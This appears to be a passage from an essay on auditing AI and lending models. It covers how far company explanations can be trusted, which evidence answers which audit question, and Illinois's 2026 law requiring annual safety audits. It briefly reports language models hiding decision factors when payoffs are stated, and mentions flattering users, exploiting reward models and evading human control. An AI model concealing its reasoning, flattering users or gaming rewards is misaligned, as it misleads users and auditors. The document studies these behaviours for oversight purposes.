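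When the researchers stated the payoffs and changed the audit rule, five commercial language models almost always switched between hiding factors and reporting them truthfully. This doesn't show that models hide factors when nobody mentions a payoff. The method also replaces one factor at a time, so it can miss joint effects, such as the penalty for a short credit history combined with high utilization.

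The same reasoning applies to companies. A regulator who tested only the factors a bank named in its explanations would never test for sex discrimination, because no bank would name sex. The New York investigators tested for it even though sex appeared in none of the explanations they received.

### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Bordt and colleagues' advice to ignore explanations works best when the auditor already knows what to test. In New York, Hansson and other customers had supplied the hypothesis. The four teams had none, and nobody can test a language model for every possible fault. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is easy to verify whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to generate the right one. An explanation too unreliable to serve as proof can still suggest a hypothesis to test.

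Bordt and colleagues could accept much of this. They agree that post-hoc explanations are useful for debugging and scientific discovery, and that an auditor's own tests may resemble explanation methods. They object to letting the company design the explanations. An auditor who runs SHAP herself and chooses the reference group has no reason to hide discrimination. If postcode has a large influence, she can investigate whether the lender is using it as a stand-in for race.

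Even a company's explanation can be a useful clue if it conflicts with other records, as Dun & Bradstreet's did in CK's case. Reasoning traces can also provide leads.

What an auditor has to examine depends on her question:

| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Did women get lower limits than men with similar credit files? | Past decisions and the applicants' data |
| Would this applicant have got a higher limit with less debt? | The model's output for an altered application |
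| Does a language model flatter its users? | Test conversations |
| Do several odd behaviours come from one objective? | Test conversations, with training data or internals to suggest and support a common cause |
| Does the model calculate with an input that has no effect on the result, like career length in warehouse model B? | Internals |
| Did a company follow its own safety rules? | Documents, logs and interviews |

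Outcome data are enough to answer the question about women's credit limits because it is about whether past lending decisions were discriminatory. A bank that gave women lower limits would have harmed them whatever its model computed internally. Questions about a model's objective are partly about its future behavior. A model that exploits reward models may behave badly in situations that no auditor has tested, and evidence about the cause can help auditors predict which ones.

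### What Illinois will require

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the first US state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York required only one audit, when a developer first became large enough for its law to apply.

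The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit requirement to companies that train models with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and have annual revenues above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with this section of the Act. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the company can't make payment depend on the result.

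The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed. The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but can stop the auditor from copying or removing them. The audit clause doesn't mention weights, activations or tests of the model.

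TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, also reports that the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms can do this work. His reply addresses auditors' skill but not the lack of standards. Goldman Sachs had to meet a standard set by anti-discrimination law, whereas an AI developer in Illinois will write much of its own standard, because the Act lists the subjects that the framework must cover and leaves most of the thresholds to the company. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company followed its framework perfectly even if the framework was weak.

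The same section of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those the developer made reasonably and in good faith. Since the audit covers compliance with the whole section, this ban may be the auditor's best argument for examining a model directly. If a developer states that its model won't evade human control, the auditor could ask for the test results behind that claim, and for access to run her own tests if those results seem inadequate. The developer might reply that she needs only its documents, and the Act doesn't specify who would settle the dispute.
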